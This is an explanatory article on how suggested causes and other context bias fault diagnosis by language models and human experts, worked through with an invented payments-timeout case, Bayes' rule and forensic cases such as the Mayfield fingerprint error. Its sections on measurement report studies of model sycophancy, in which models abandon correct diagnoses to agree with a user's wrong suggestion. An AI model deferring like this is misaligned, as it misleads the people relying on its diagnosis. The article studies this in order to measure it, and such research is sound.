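# How Context and Prior Hypotheses Bias Language Models in Fault Diagnosis

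## Diagnosing a fault from a report, logs and a suspected cause

Fault diagnosis means finding out why something has gone wrong. A physician works from a patient's complaints and test results, and a software engineer works from error messages and measurements. Both reason from symptoms back to a cause that they usually cannot see directly. The reasoning is uncertain because different causes can produce the same symptoms.

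In root-cause analysis, engineers who run large computer systems trace a failure from its symptoms back to the fault that started it. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, describe how a single failure can cascade through the components of a cloud system, so that the alarm goes off far from the fault. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, use the term "fault propagation path" for the route from the faulty service, through services that depend on one another, to the visible symptom.

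Language models now do some fault diagnosis. Amazon Web Services has made a diagnosis product, DevOps Agent, generally available, according to InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation* (2026). AWS says the system correlates measurements, code and deployment records, and shares the hypotheses it explored along with its root-cause findings. People who ask such a system for a cause usually give it background, opinions and earlier conclusions as well as evidence. This task context, meaning everything a diagnostician receives besides the direct evidence of the fault, can improve or bias a diagnosis.

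### Several causes for one symptom

The running example is an invented case in which a company's payments service begins to time out. When a customer presses "pay", the service requests data from its database but gets no answer within the time limit. An engineer opens a ticket, the written report of the incident, and blames last night's database upgrade.

The real cause is a connection-pool leak, not what she suspects. The service keeps a fixed pool of open database connections and lends one to each request, because opening a new connection every time would be slow. Three days ago a programmer released code that sometimes borrows a connection and never returns it. The number of free connections fell until none were left this morning, and requests now wait without getting one.

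The team doesn't know this yet. As far as they can tell, the upgrade may have slowed the database, the service may be leaking connections, or a network fault may be dropping traffic between the two machines. Any of these would make payments time out.

*A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) gives this situation a formal definition. It starts from a model of how the system can behave, an observation o, and a space H of hypotheses. The diagnosis Δ is then a set:

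Δ = { h in H : at least one behaviour that the model allows under h is consistent with o }

In the payments case, H contains the upgrade, the leak and the network fault. If o is only "requests time out", Δ contains all three. If we also observe that the database answers every query within a few milliseconds of receiving it, a slow database drops out of the set. The definition requires only consistency. Abductive diagnosis is stricter because it requires each candidate to logically imply the observation or part of it. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, traces abduction to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and describes it as inferring a hypothesis that would make sense of an observation if the hypothesis were true.

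Working engineers do the same thing less formally. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter from its guide to running large services, describes a cycle of forming hypotheses about the cause and testing them against the system. In one example, similar to the payments case, a server cannot reach its database because either the network has failed or the database is refusing connections. Logging in to the database with the server's credentials can rule out a refusal. A ping, a small test message sent to the database machine, may rule out a network failure. However, if a firewall admits only certain addresses, the ping can fail from an engineer's computer when it would have succeeded from the server.

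A test is worth running only if the rival causes would produce different results. Suppose the team finds that every connection in the payments pool is taken. A leak could cause this, but so could a slow database, since each request would hold its connection for longer. Checking what the connections are doing would distinguish the two, because a leak would leave most of them idle and still assigned to requests that ended long ago, while a slow database would keep them busy running queries.

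Google's chapter also recounts a real investigation in which a plausible theory failed such a test. An application had become much slower, and a developer noticed that the slowdown coincided with a rise in one kind of database call, which is often a sign of a missing index (a lookup structure that speeds searches). The engineers then saw that images were also loading slowly, which a missing index could not explain because the images did not come from that database. The cause turned out to be a bug in access control. A security scanner had triggered it, leaving behind thousands of stray records that the application checked on every request. Google adds that many failures have several causes acting together, so the single root cause of the payments case is a simplification.

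### From a single answer to an agent

The simplest way to use a language model for diagnosis is to put the alerts and a description of the system into one prompt and ask for the cause. The model answers in one pass, without looking anything up. Riddell and colleagues call this the "straight-shot" workflow.

The model writes that diagnosis one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and selects one. The program then appends the selected token to the text, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, and the next prediction starts from the lengthened text. For a prompt x and an answer of n tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

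P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The prediction depends on everything to the right of the vertical bar. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) states that each token is conditioned on the prompt and on all the tokens before it. The engineer's phrase about the upgrade is part of x, so it can affect the probability of every word in the diagnosis. The words the model has already written can affect later words in the same way. If its answer opens by naming the upgrade, the explanation that follows depends on that opening and is not an independent check of it.

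The model needs this kind of conditioning to use the logs, so it isn't a defect in itself. But the model receives both the engineer's guess and a measured response time as tokens, and its training determines how differently it treats them.

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. In the common ReAct pattern (from "reasoning" and "acting"), the model writes a thought, issues an action such as a log query, receives the result, and uses it to write the next thought. In the payments case, an agent might note that a slow database would explain the timeouts, then query the database's response times and find them normal. It could then check the connection pool, and after that the age of the borrowed connections. Other agents write out a whole plan first and adjust it as results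 come in.

The record of such a run, with its thoughts, tool calls and results, is the reasoning trace. It differs from a call trace, which logs the requests that services send to one another. Lu and colleagues break each run into rounds of thought, action and result. They argue that a single snapshot of a system cannot capture how an expert works, forming a hypothesis and then going back for more evidence. An agent can fetch evidence that the prompt lacks, but its early thoughts influence which evidence it sees. An agent that has written "the upgrade is the probable cause" may keep querying the database and never open the pool's statistics.

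Microsoft gives an example of a better diagnostic loop in the documentation for its Azure SRE Agent, a diagnosis product named after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. The agent investigates a burst of server errors on an ordering service. It first considers a recent deployment but rejects it, because the last one was three days old and the error rate had been stable until half an hour before. It then finds the database at 98% of its capacity, with queries taking four times their normal duration, and traces the problem to a missing index. This is a vendor's illustration, not a measure of performance. The agent's first step would have wrongly ruled out the release that caused the leak in the payments case, which was also three days old, because a slow leak can take days to show.

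Long investigations are also complicated by the limited number of tokens a model can take in at once. Anthropic describes three remedies. The agent can summarise its history and continue from the summary, keep notes outside the conversation and read them back later, or hand parts of the work to other agents that start afresh and report back only condensed findings. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, keeps decisions and unresolved bugs in its summary and discards redundant tool output. A diagnosis agent that summarises its history this way could keep its conclusion about the upgrade but lose the readings that led to it.

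### What the model receives

Anthropic uses "context" to mean all the tokens available to a model when it writes. Task context is narrower because it excludes the direct evidence. Laying out the material from the payments case makes the difference easier to see.

| Kind of material | Example from the payments case |
|---|---|
| Symptoms | Payment requests have been failing after 30 seconds since 9:10 |
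| Logs and metrics | Log entries about requests waiting for a connection; a graph of connections in use |
| Background on the system | A list of the services that share the database; the dates of recent changes |
| Past incidents | A note that an upgrade slowed the same database in March |
| A reporter's suspicion | "I think last night's database upgrade did this" |
| An earlier diagnosis | The night shift's entry: "cause: upgrade" |
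| The model's own earlier conclusions | A line in the agent's notes calling the upgrade the probable cause |

Symptoms, logs and metrics are direct evidence. Logs are time-stamped messages that programs write as they run, and metrics are quantities measured over time, such as memory in use. Everything below these in the table is task context. Real systems use the same range of inputs. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, lists metrics, call traces, code, tickets and knowledge bases among the inputs that researchers have combined with logs.

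Some task context contains a hypothesis that isn't presented as one. Microsoft's *Memory system in SRE Agent preview* explains how a team can save standing notes for its agent, and one sample note is an instruction to check the health of a particular cache (a store of recently used data) first whenever responses are slow. This is sound advice if the cache is usually at fault, but it also gives the agent an initial hypothesis. The product also stores the root cause found in each session and retrieves it when a similar problem comes up, so that the agent "jumps to likely causes faster". If the stored cause was wrong, the agent retrieves it as if it were an established finding.

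The request itself may include a suspected cause. One of Microsoft's sample questions for the agent is why the payment service's responses have been slow since yesterday, which gives a symptom and a time. Another sample is a request to correlate a recent deployment with a jump in server errors, which also gives the deployment as a suspected cause.

### Observation and conjecture

Observations are about what happened, and conjectures are about why it happened. "Payments began to time out at 9:10" and "the database upgrade finished at 2:00" are observations, while "the upgrade slowed the database" is a conjecture. "Payments have timed out since the upgrade" reports only the order of events, but many readers will infer that the upgrade caused the timeouts. The phrase "upgrade-related timeouts" presents that conjecture as part of the symptom. In medicine, "my chest has hurt since this morning"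 is an observation and "I am having a heart attack" is a conjecture.

In a 1999 essay on how to report software bugs, the programmer Simon Tatham asked reporters to distinguish facts from speculation. They could leave out the speculation, but not the facts. One of his colleagues, when asked what had gone wrong, would answer with his current theory of the cause. If the theory was right, half the work was already done, but it was often wrong, and the two of them could spend half an hour inspecting code that had no fault.

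Observations and conjectures in a fault report can each be right or wrong. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl et al., 2026) describes the tickets that reach the software team for Volvo's driverless mining trucks. People often write them in the field after a truck has stopped, and they can mistakenly record a time several minutes after the fault began. Some reporters also add a theory. Experienced operators do sometimes spot problems that are not obvious in the logs, but their guesses can also mislead an investigation. These are reasons to keep conjectures but label them, and some teams separate them from the observations in each ticket before starting the analysis.

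The engineer in the payments case had good reason to suspect the upgrade, which was the latest change anyone remembered. Google advises looking early at whatever changed last, because a working system tends to keep working until something disturbs it. A good diagnostician should give her suspicion some weight, depending on how likely the upgrade is to have caused the fault.

Six effects can push the diagnosis further than that weight justifies. Irrelevant information, such as the name of the customer who complained first, can change the verdict even though it has no bearing on any of the three causes. A framing effect is a change of judgement caused by wording alone, such as whether a ticket is worded as 10% of payments failing or 90% succeeding. Anchoring means giving the upgrade more weight than the evidence supports because it came up early. Deference, which researchers call sycophancy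 in language models, means agreeing with the engineer at the expense of accuracy. Under confirmation bias, an agent that already favours the upgrade looks for signs of a slow database and reads ambiguous ones as support. Premature closure means ending the investigation with the upgrade as the answer before anyone has tested the leak or the network.

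## When a suspected cause should change the diagnosis

The engineer who blames the database upgrade may be right, since she works with the payments service every day and may know things about it that aren't in the logs. A diagnosis can reasonably move towards the upgrade after she names it, so we need a standard for how far it should move before we can call it biased.

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, supplies one. Take the probability of each cause before the new evidence arrived, and multiply it by the probability that this evidence would appear if that cause were the true one. Then divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the results add up to 1. For a cause h among the candidates h₁ to hₙ, and a piece of evidence e:

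P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / [ P(e | h₁) · P(h₁) + … + P(e | hₙ) · P(hₙ) ]

P(h) is the prior probability, P(e | h) the likelihood and P(h | e) the posterior probability. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) apply Bayes' rule to language models and argue that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence. The engineer's guess then enters the formula as e, just as a log entry would.

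### The payments case in numbers

Suppose that a database upgrade caused 20% of past timeouts of this kind, a connection leak caused 50% and a network fault caused 30%. These base rates are the priors. Suppose also that the engineer names the true cause 60% of the time and each of the two wrong causes 20% of the time.

She names the upgrade. The products are 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the upgrade, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the leak and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for the network. Dividing each by their sum, 0.28, gives 0.43, 0.36 and 0.21. The upgrade has gone from the least likely cause to the most likely, so a team that had to act before reading any logs should start with the upgrade.

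The team then reads the logs, which show requests waiting for a connection but few slow database queries. The probability of seeing such logs is 0.1 after a bad upgrade, 0.6 with a leak and 0.2 with a network fault.

| | Upgrade | Leak | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Probability that she names the upgrade | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| After her guess | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
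| Probability of these logs | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| After her guess and the logs | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| After the logs alone | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.16 |

Her guess should raise the probability of the upgrade from 0.05 to 0.14, but the leak is still five times as likely. The guess multiplies the odds of the upgrade relative to the leak by 3 (0.6 ÷ 0.2), while the logs divide them by 6 (0.6 ÷ 0.1). For the upgrade to be more likely than the leak after these logs, she would have to be more than 15 times as likely to name the upgrade when it was the cause as when the leak was. In this set-up, that means being right more than about 88% of the time.

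The model should raise its probability that the upgrade is the cause above 0.05, because her guess is useful evidence, but raising it to 0.5 would give the guess too much weight. Forensic scientists disagree about whether the person who reads the evidence should hear such a guess at all, but whoever combines the guess with the evidence has to give the guess some weight.

The upgrade is still the cause in about one in seven cases with exactly this evidence. A team that investigated the leak in those cases would have reasoned well but been wrong. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) likewise judge an update by how well the evidence available at the time supports it, not by whether the new answer proves correct. They treat Bayes' rule as a standard and do not claim that models follow it. They also point out that people in ordinary conversation usually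 don't know how informative a source is. Similarly, a real team would rarely know its engineer's hit rate.

Models respond to a source's stated accuracy. Shapira and colleagues took general-knowledge questions that GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had answered correctly, and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models switched to the wrong answer more often when the prompt gave the claim's source a higher past accuracy. They were right to give more weight to more accurate sources, but this result doesn't show whether they adjusted by the right amount.

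### Counting the same evidence twice

The calculation treated the guess and the logs as separate pieces of evidence. This is valid only if the two are independent once the true cause is known. If the engineer formed her suspicion by reading the same log lines the model is about to read, a model that reads them properly already has everything that went into her guess. The right figure for the upgrade is then 0.05, and raising it to 0.14 counts those lines twice.

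Repetition makes the error worse. The night shift's entry, the ticket and the agent's own notes may all name the upgrade as the cause because each was copied from the one before. A model that treated them as three independent guesses, each as reliable as the engineer's, would multiply the odds of the upgrade by 3 three times. It would then give the upgrade a probability of 0.60 and the leak 0.33, letting a single guess, counted three times, outweigh the evidence in the logs.

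In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in medicine. A new symptom or test result provides new evidence, whereas another person's diagnosis may only reinterpret findings already available. Such an opinion can still help, because a second reader may notice a line that the first one missed or know what an obscure error code means. Its value depends on what the second reader saw and knew, so it helps if a ticket explains the basis for a suspicion. For example, "I think it was the upgrade, because the same thing happened in March" gives the model something to check.

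A guess can also be uninformative because of how someone arrived at it. If the engineer always blames the latest change, she is as likely to name the upgrade when there is a leak as when the database is slow. The three likelihoods are then equal and cancel out of the formula, so her guess should not change the probabilities.

### Base rates and arbitrary numbers

For the same reason, a random number should not influence an estimate. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman rigged a wheel to stop at either 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who had seen 10 estimated 25%, and those who had seen 65 estimated 45%. The wheel was no more likely to stop at 65 if the true percentage was high, so its number should have had no effect.

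Collins contrasts this with pricing a four-bedroom house by starting from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door. That price is informative, and the buyer only has to adjust it for the extra bedroom. A base rate is also an informative starting point. The 0.5 for the leak is the share of earlier timeouts that leaks caused, so it is relevant to this one. But a base rate has to come from comparable cases. The share of leaks among all the company's failures, including broken disks and expired certificates, would be a poor prior for a timeout.

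Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, make the same distinction for physicians. They suggest "you are the 47th patient today" as an example of a number unrelated to any disease. But giving physicians a disease's base rate as an explicit starting point can improve their estimates, because people tend to neglect base rates when they judge a particular case.

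### Candidate causes as a debugging aid

In *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, Alaboudi and LaToza (2020) studied how much a good hypothesis helps a programmer. They began with recordings of three developers who broadcast their work online. One spent about 20 minutes on an error, trying out causes he had found on the web, until two viewers suggested a problem with how his program linked to a library. He searched for that problem and fixed the fault.

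In the main experiment, 20 participants from a graduate software engineering course, with a median of two years in industry, each debugged three short web programs. For each program, they had seven minutes to run it without seeing its code, ten to read the code and documentation, and 20 to edit and run it. They wrote down their hypotheses at every stage. Each participant worked on one program without help. For another, they received two possible fault locations in the code, and for the remaining one, two candidate hypotheses with steps for testing each. In each pair, the first item was wrong and the second was right.

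Only three of the 27 first-stage hypotheses from participants without help were correct. Across all three conditions, participants who had a correct hypothesis by the second stage had about five times the odds of fixing the fault (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), according to a logistic regression that controlled for experience, technical knowledge and the program. But in six of the 20 unsuccessful sessions, the participant had the right hypothesis at that stage and could not use it to fix the fault.

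Giving participants fault locations had no significant effect on their hypotheses or their success. Giving them candidate hypotheses did help, with an odds ratio of 6.24. Alaboudi and LaToza describe this as making developers six times more likely to succeed, but an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. Participants fixed 16 of 20 faults with candidate hypotheses, 13 of 20 with fault locations and 11 of 20 with no help. The success rate with candidate hypotheses was therefore about 1.5 times the rate with no help, a substantial gain for such a small experiment.

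The conditions were favourable to the hypotheses, because every pair included the true cause and instructions for checking it, and every program was shorter than 50 lines. The experiment supports giving a diagnostician several candidate causes to test, but it can't show what happens when a ticket contains a single wrong guess and no test for it, as in the payments case.

### Measures of influence

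Researchers usually check whether a suggestion biases a model with a paired test, in which the model diagnoses the same case with and without the suggestion. Martínez and Martínez explain why the version without the suggestion is necessary, using an experiment in which a diagnosis suggested by the patient shifted physicians' decisions. Nobody had recorded what the physicians suspected beforehand, so the experiment could not show whether the suggestion changed their first impression or made them read the later evidence selectively. Martínez and Martínez recommend including a control condition with no suggestion and asking some participants for their hypotheses before the suggestion arrives. This is easy with a language model because each version can run in a fresh conversation.

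The simplest measure is how much accuracy the model loses when the prompt includes the suggestion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published hospital cases, running each case 20 times. They measured how often the model's list of possible diagnoses included the true one. This rate fell by 5.4 percentage points on average when the prompt included the reasoning of a clinician who had missed the true diagnosis. It fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and hardly changed for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting.

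Researchers measure the share of errors that match the suggestion as well as the drop in accuracy, because any extra text might lower accuracy by distracting the model. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, told 23 open-weight models that several other models had all chosen the same answer, which was wrong. When the models abandoned a correct answer on GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each, they switched to the suggested answer 89.4% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced about a third.

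In a test of open-ended diagnosis, Fang and colleagues showed seven models each whole case, then a wrong diagnosis attributed to "experienced clinicians". When models changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, the new diagnosis matched the suggestion between 49.2% (GPT-OSS-20B) and 97.2% (MedGemma-27B) of the time. Models sometimes give a plausible wrong answer even when nobody suggests it, so these rates should also be compared with how often each model gives the same answer unprompted.

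Accuracy can also stay level while many answers change. If a model loses ten correct diagnoses and gains ten others, its total is the same although 20 answers have moved. Counting the changes in each direction avoids this. Let A be the accuracy without suggestions, h the share of right answers that become wrong and g the share of wrong answers that become right. Then:

accuracy with suggestions = A · (1 − h) + (1 − A) · g

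*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) defines h and g in almost these terms, measuring h under wrong persuasion and g under correct persuasion. Lopez and colleagues call g "corrigibility" and 1 − h "resilience", while Hussain and Nielbo call them "Receptivity" and "Resistance".

Atwell and colleagues compare the size of a change with what the evidence justified, which none of these measures does. They ask a model for its prior, likelihoods and posterior, then check the posterior against Bayes' rule. Their tasks involved forecasting conversations and judging morals and customs, and the models were small or inexpensive. Even with no user opinion in the prompt, the root-mean-square error ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B. Some answers changed too much in response to the evidence and others too little. When a model had changed its answer too little, a user's opinion could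 accidentally push it closer to the correct figure, so a smaller error doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning.

### Why a test needs correct suggestions

Many experiments use only wrong suggestions. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), for example, added a wrong answer to each problem under the words "My take", with various justifications. Every model configuration lost accuracy, including DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. This shows that the suggestions affected the answers, but not that the models relied on them too much.

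A perfect Bayesian would fail the same kind of test. In the payments case, before anyone has read the logs, the best answer without the engineer's guess is always the leak, which is right 50% of the time. With her guess, the best answer is whatever she names, which is right 60% of the time. If an experimenter keeps only the cases in which she is wrong, the perfect Bayesian scores zero.

In the invented results below, three models each read the logs and diagnose 100 incidents. For the last column, we assume the reporter names the true cause 60% of the time.

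| | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Correct suggestion | Reporter right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 correct | 60 correct | 90 correct | 78 correct |
| Model B | 70 correct | 60 correct | 72 correct | 67 correct |
| Model C | 70 correct | 70 correct | 70 correct | 70 correct |

A test with only wrong suggestions would rate models A and B as equally biased and C as the best of the three. Including correct suggestions puts A first, because it loses ten diagnoses to wrong suggestions but gains 20 from correct ones. Model B adopts the reporter's errors but gains almost nothing when she is right. Model C's diagnoses never change, so her correct suggestions don't improve them. The ranking also depends on the reporter's accuracy, and model A would do better without her guesses if she were right less than a third of the time.

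Real models show similar differences. After each model had given a diagnosis, Lopez and colleagues had a clinician argue for another one. GPT-4o switched to the correct diagnosis in every case it had got wrong, but it also gave up 97.0% of its correct diagnoses for a plausible wrong one. Qwen3-80B-A3B-Thinking gave up only 6.6% of its correct diagnoses but accepted just 11.9% of valid corrections, so a test with only wrong suggestions would overrate it. A test with only correct suggestions would overrate a model that copies them. Lopez and colleagues note this problem in one of their own results. Expert reasoning raised the share of lists containing the true diagnosis by 20.4 points, but the expert's list included the answer, so a model could improve by copying it.

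Models that resist wrong suggestions often also make less use of correct ones. In a test by Shapira and colleagues where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When the same suggestion came from a more credible source, the figures were 27% and 98%, so the model that deferred less to users also made less use of good information. Hussain and Nielbo found the same trade-off when they tested remedies. With reflection, the strongest published method they tried, the share of correct answers that models kept under pressure rose by 7.9 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but the share of wrong answers that they corrected fell by 15.3 points.

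People also face this trade-off. Collins discusses an experiment in which participants were told that an AI system was 85% accurate, when its real accuracy was about 60%. They did worse than unaided people on the cases the system got wrong, and the experimenters called this anchoring bias. Collins objects that it was reasonable to rely on a source with that stated accuracy. He also notes that whenever a change to the procedure made participants follow wrong advice less often, it made them follow correct advice less often too.

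*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 46 physicians who received advice from a language model. On cases they had got wrong, the physicians accepted 77% of correct advice when it came with a supporting citation, compared with 34% when it didn't. On cases they had got right, they resisted 35% of wrong advice with a citation, compared with 92% without one.

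## Irrelevant case information, in forensic examiners and in models

An engineer's guess about the cause of a fault is some evidence of that cause. Other material in a case file, such as the name of the customer who complained first, has no bearing on it. Forensic scientists have debated this kind of material for two decades because, as Gardner, Kelley and colleagues (2019) noted when they surveyed analysts about what they consider relevant, examiners often receive information that may have nothing to do with their work. For example, a fingerprint examiner may know that the suspect has confessed before examining the prints.

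### The Mayfield fingerprint

On 11 March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, killing about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and sent the prints abroad through Interpol. Eight days after the attack, the FBI Laboratory attributed one of them to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The print was not his. In *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General traced how the mistake happened.

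A computer search of millions of prints had returned 20 candidates, including Mayfield. An FBI examiner compared their prints with the one from the bag and identified it as Mayfield's. A second examiner verified the identification, and a unit chief agreed. On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. Two days later the FBI's examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident". The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May, and on 19 May an independent expert appointed by the court also attributed the print to him. That same day, the Spanish police identified it as the print of an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield to home detention the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

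The Inspector General found that when the examiners made the identification, they did not know that Mayfield is a Muslim or that he had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, so neither fact could have influenced it. The main reason for the error was that the prints were unusually alike. Ten "points", places where a ridge ends or splits, were arranged in much the same way in the print from the bag, on Mayfield's finger and on Daoud's. A search of a very large database can easily find a print this similar from the wrong person, because the program looks for the most similar prints it holds, whether or not the right one is among them.

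After finding those ten points, the examiners began to reason backwards. They saw further details in the blurred print from the bag because Mayfield's clear print had led them to expect them. They also explained away differences, attributing the mismatch across the whole upper left part of the print to a second touch, perhaps by another finger, although the ridges ran consistently across the gap. Mayfield's print had biased them, but nobody could have withheld it, because their job was to compare the two prints. The Inspector General therefore recommended that examiners record what they see in the unknown print before they look at the suspect's.

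Mayfield's background became important later, when the Spanish police reported their negative result. By then, the examiners had learned about his religion and his client. One of them admitted that if the print had seemed to belong to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from washing-machine advertisements, the laboratory might have re-examined it more sceptically and caught the error. The Inspector General concluded that knowledge of Mayfield's background contributed to the failure to reconsider, though less than the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's overconfidence.

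Reviewers agreed less about the second examiner, who knew the first one's conclusion before he began. Some members of an international panel convened by the FBI thought this had tainted his verification. The Inspector General found no compelling evidence that it had, partly because the court's expert made the same mistake without a colleague to contradict. However, that expert also knew the FBI's conclusion, because the court had appointed him to review it. He was under no pressure to agree with a colleague, but he may still have expected to find a match.

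### Experiments with fingerprint and DNA examiners

We can't know from the Mayfield case what the examiners would have decided with less information. Dror, Charlton and Péron tested this in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006) by showing examiners their own past cases. Charlton ran a British police fingerprint laboratory and was certain the examiners would not change their minds, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*.

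Five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience agreed to be tested at some point without warning. Months later, a colleague handed each of them a pair of prints and said it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. Each pair actually came from a real investigation in which the same expert had judged it a definite match about five years before. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing of the experiment, had confirmed that all five pairs matched. The participants had unlimited time and were told to ignore the background and consider only the prints.

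One expert again called the prints a match. Three now called them a definite non-match, and the fifth said there was too little information to decide.

Dror and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and the context strong. They argue that even if they had tested 45 more experts and none had changed a decision, a troubling share (four in 50, or 8%) would still have been susceptible. That argument fails if examiners change their decisions about that often anyway, and in a retest cited by Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013), examiners who saw the same fingerprints twice reached different conclusions about 10% of the time. Dror and colleagues' experiment had no group that re-examined its old prints without the Madrid story, so we can't directly subtract this ordinary inconsistency from the result.

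Chance alone is still a poor explanation for the result. If each of the five experts had a 10% chance of changing a decision for no particular reason, four or more would do so about once in 2,000 such experiments. Such a result would be more likely if these prints were harder than average, but they would have to be much harder to make it unremarkable.

The colleague's story was itself evidence about whether the prints matched. If the pair really was the one that the FBI had matched in error, the prints did not match. An expert who believed the colleague and wanted only to give the right answer should have said "non-match" without examining the prints. By the Bayesian standard, then, the experts may have given the story no more weight than it deserved. Their error was to use it at all, since their instructions were to report on the prints alone.

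Dror and Charlton published a second experiment in 2006 with more ordinary information, such as a confession or other evidence for or against the suspect. Six experts each judged eight pairs of prints that they had judged before, believing them to be new cases. They changed their earlier decision on six of the 48 pairs (12.5%), and only two experts were consistent throughout. This rate is close to the 10% found in the retest, so it could be ordinary inconsistency. But the changes were more common when the experts had received information about the case, which is evidence that context had an effect. They were also more common when the comparison was difficult. Six changes are too few to measure either pattern well, but everyday case information clearly had a much smaller effect than the Madrid story.

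Even DNA evidence, which has a reputation for objectivity, sometimes needs interpretation. When a sample contains DNA from several people, an analyst has to decide whether a suspect could be one of them. For *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, Dror and Hampikian (2011) gave 17 North American examiners the data from a criminal case that the courts had already decided, without telling them about the case. The examiners disagreed with one another, and most of them disagreed with the original laboratory's conclusion.

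The disagreement among the 17 examiners shows that interpreting this mixture involved judgement. It is weaker evidence of bias, because only the original laboratory knew the details of the case, and its methods may also have differed. Dror and Hampikian say only that the context may have influenced the result. A stronger test would have given these details to half of the examiners, chosen at random.

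### Task-relevant information

The US National Commission on Forensic Science, in *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* (2015), proposed that examiners "rely solely on task-relevant information when performing forensic analyses". Information is task-relevant if it helps the examiner draw a conclusion from the physical evidence by correctly applying an accepted method. The material a fingerprint was left on is task-relevant, because a soft plastic bag distorts a print in ways that glass does not. A confession is task-irrelevant, because no method of comparing ridges uses one.

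An obvious objection to shielding forensic examiners from confessions is that a confession is evidence of guilt. Kassin et al. (2025) recommend shielding partly to prevent wrongful convictions, since innocent people sometimes confess. But if guilty suspects confess more often than innocent ones, an examiner who takes confessions into account could be right more often than one who does not. *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* (Kaye, 2015) considers a general form of this objection. Statisticians often accept an estimate that is biased in one direction if it is usually closer to the truth, and on this argument a forensic laboratory could do the same.

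Kaye replies that the more accurate conclusion is not the one the examiner has been asked for. The examiner should report how strongly the print points to the suspect, and a judge or jury should combine that report with everything else. The division of labour follows from Bayes' rule. Let S mean that the suspect left the print, N that someone else did, C that the suspect confessed, and E the features that the examiner sees in the print. Then:

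P(S | C, E) / P(N | C, E) = [ P(S) / P(N) ] · [ P(C | S) / P(C | N) ] · [ P(E | S) / P(E | N) ]

The left side is the odds that the suspect left the print, given all the evidence. The examiner supplies only the last factor, which compares the probability of these features if the suspect left the print with their probability if someone else did. The court supplies the other two. The formula holds if C and E are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whose finger touched the bag, we can learn nothing more from the confession about what the print looks like. Kaye uses conditional independence as a test of relevance. The examiner doesn't need to know about the confession, because it leaves the last factor unchanged, but does need to know the material of the bag, which can change that factor.

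If an examiner lets the confession influence the last factor, the court counts the confession twice. The same can happen in the payments case. After the team reads the logs, the leak is 15 times as likely as the upgrade, and the engineer's guess properly reduces this to five times. But if a diagnosis agent has already included her guess in its answer without saying so, she may mistake the answer for an independent reading of the logs and add her suspicion again. The leak will then seem less than twice as likely as the upgrade.

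Mixing the two kinds of information also makes a method hard to evaluate. Kaye describes a study that compared examiners' judgements of hairs under a microscope with later DNA tests. The judgements had some value, but the examiners also knew about the cases, so nobody could tell how much of that value came from examining the hair. A team that tests a log-reading model on old tickets, with the reporters' theories still in them, has the same problem, because a good score might mean that the model reads logs well or that the reporters usually guess right.

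All this assumes that someone else will combine the evidence. In court the jury does this, but a physician or a diagnosis agent usually has to both read the evidence and name the cause. The rule can still apply to separate steps of the work, so that the agent reads the logs in one step and considers the engineer's suspicion in a later one. Forensic laboratories can do something similar with linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners receive information in a fixed order.

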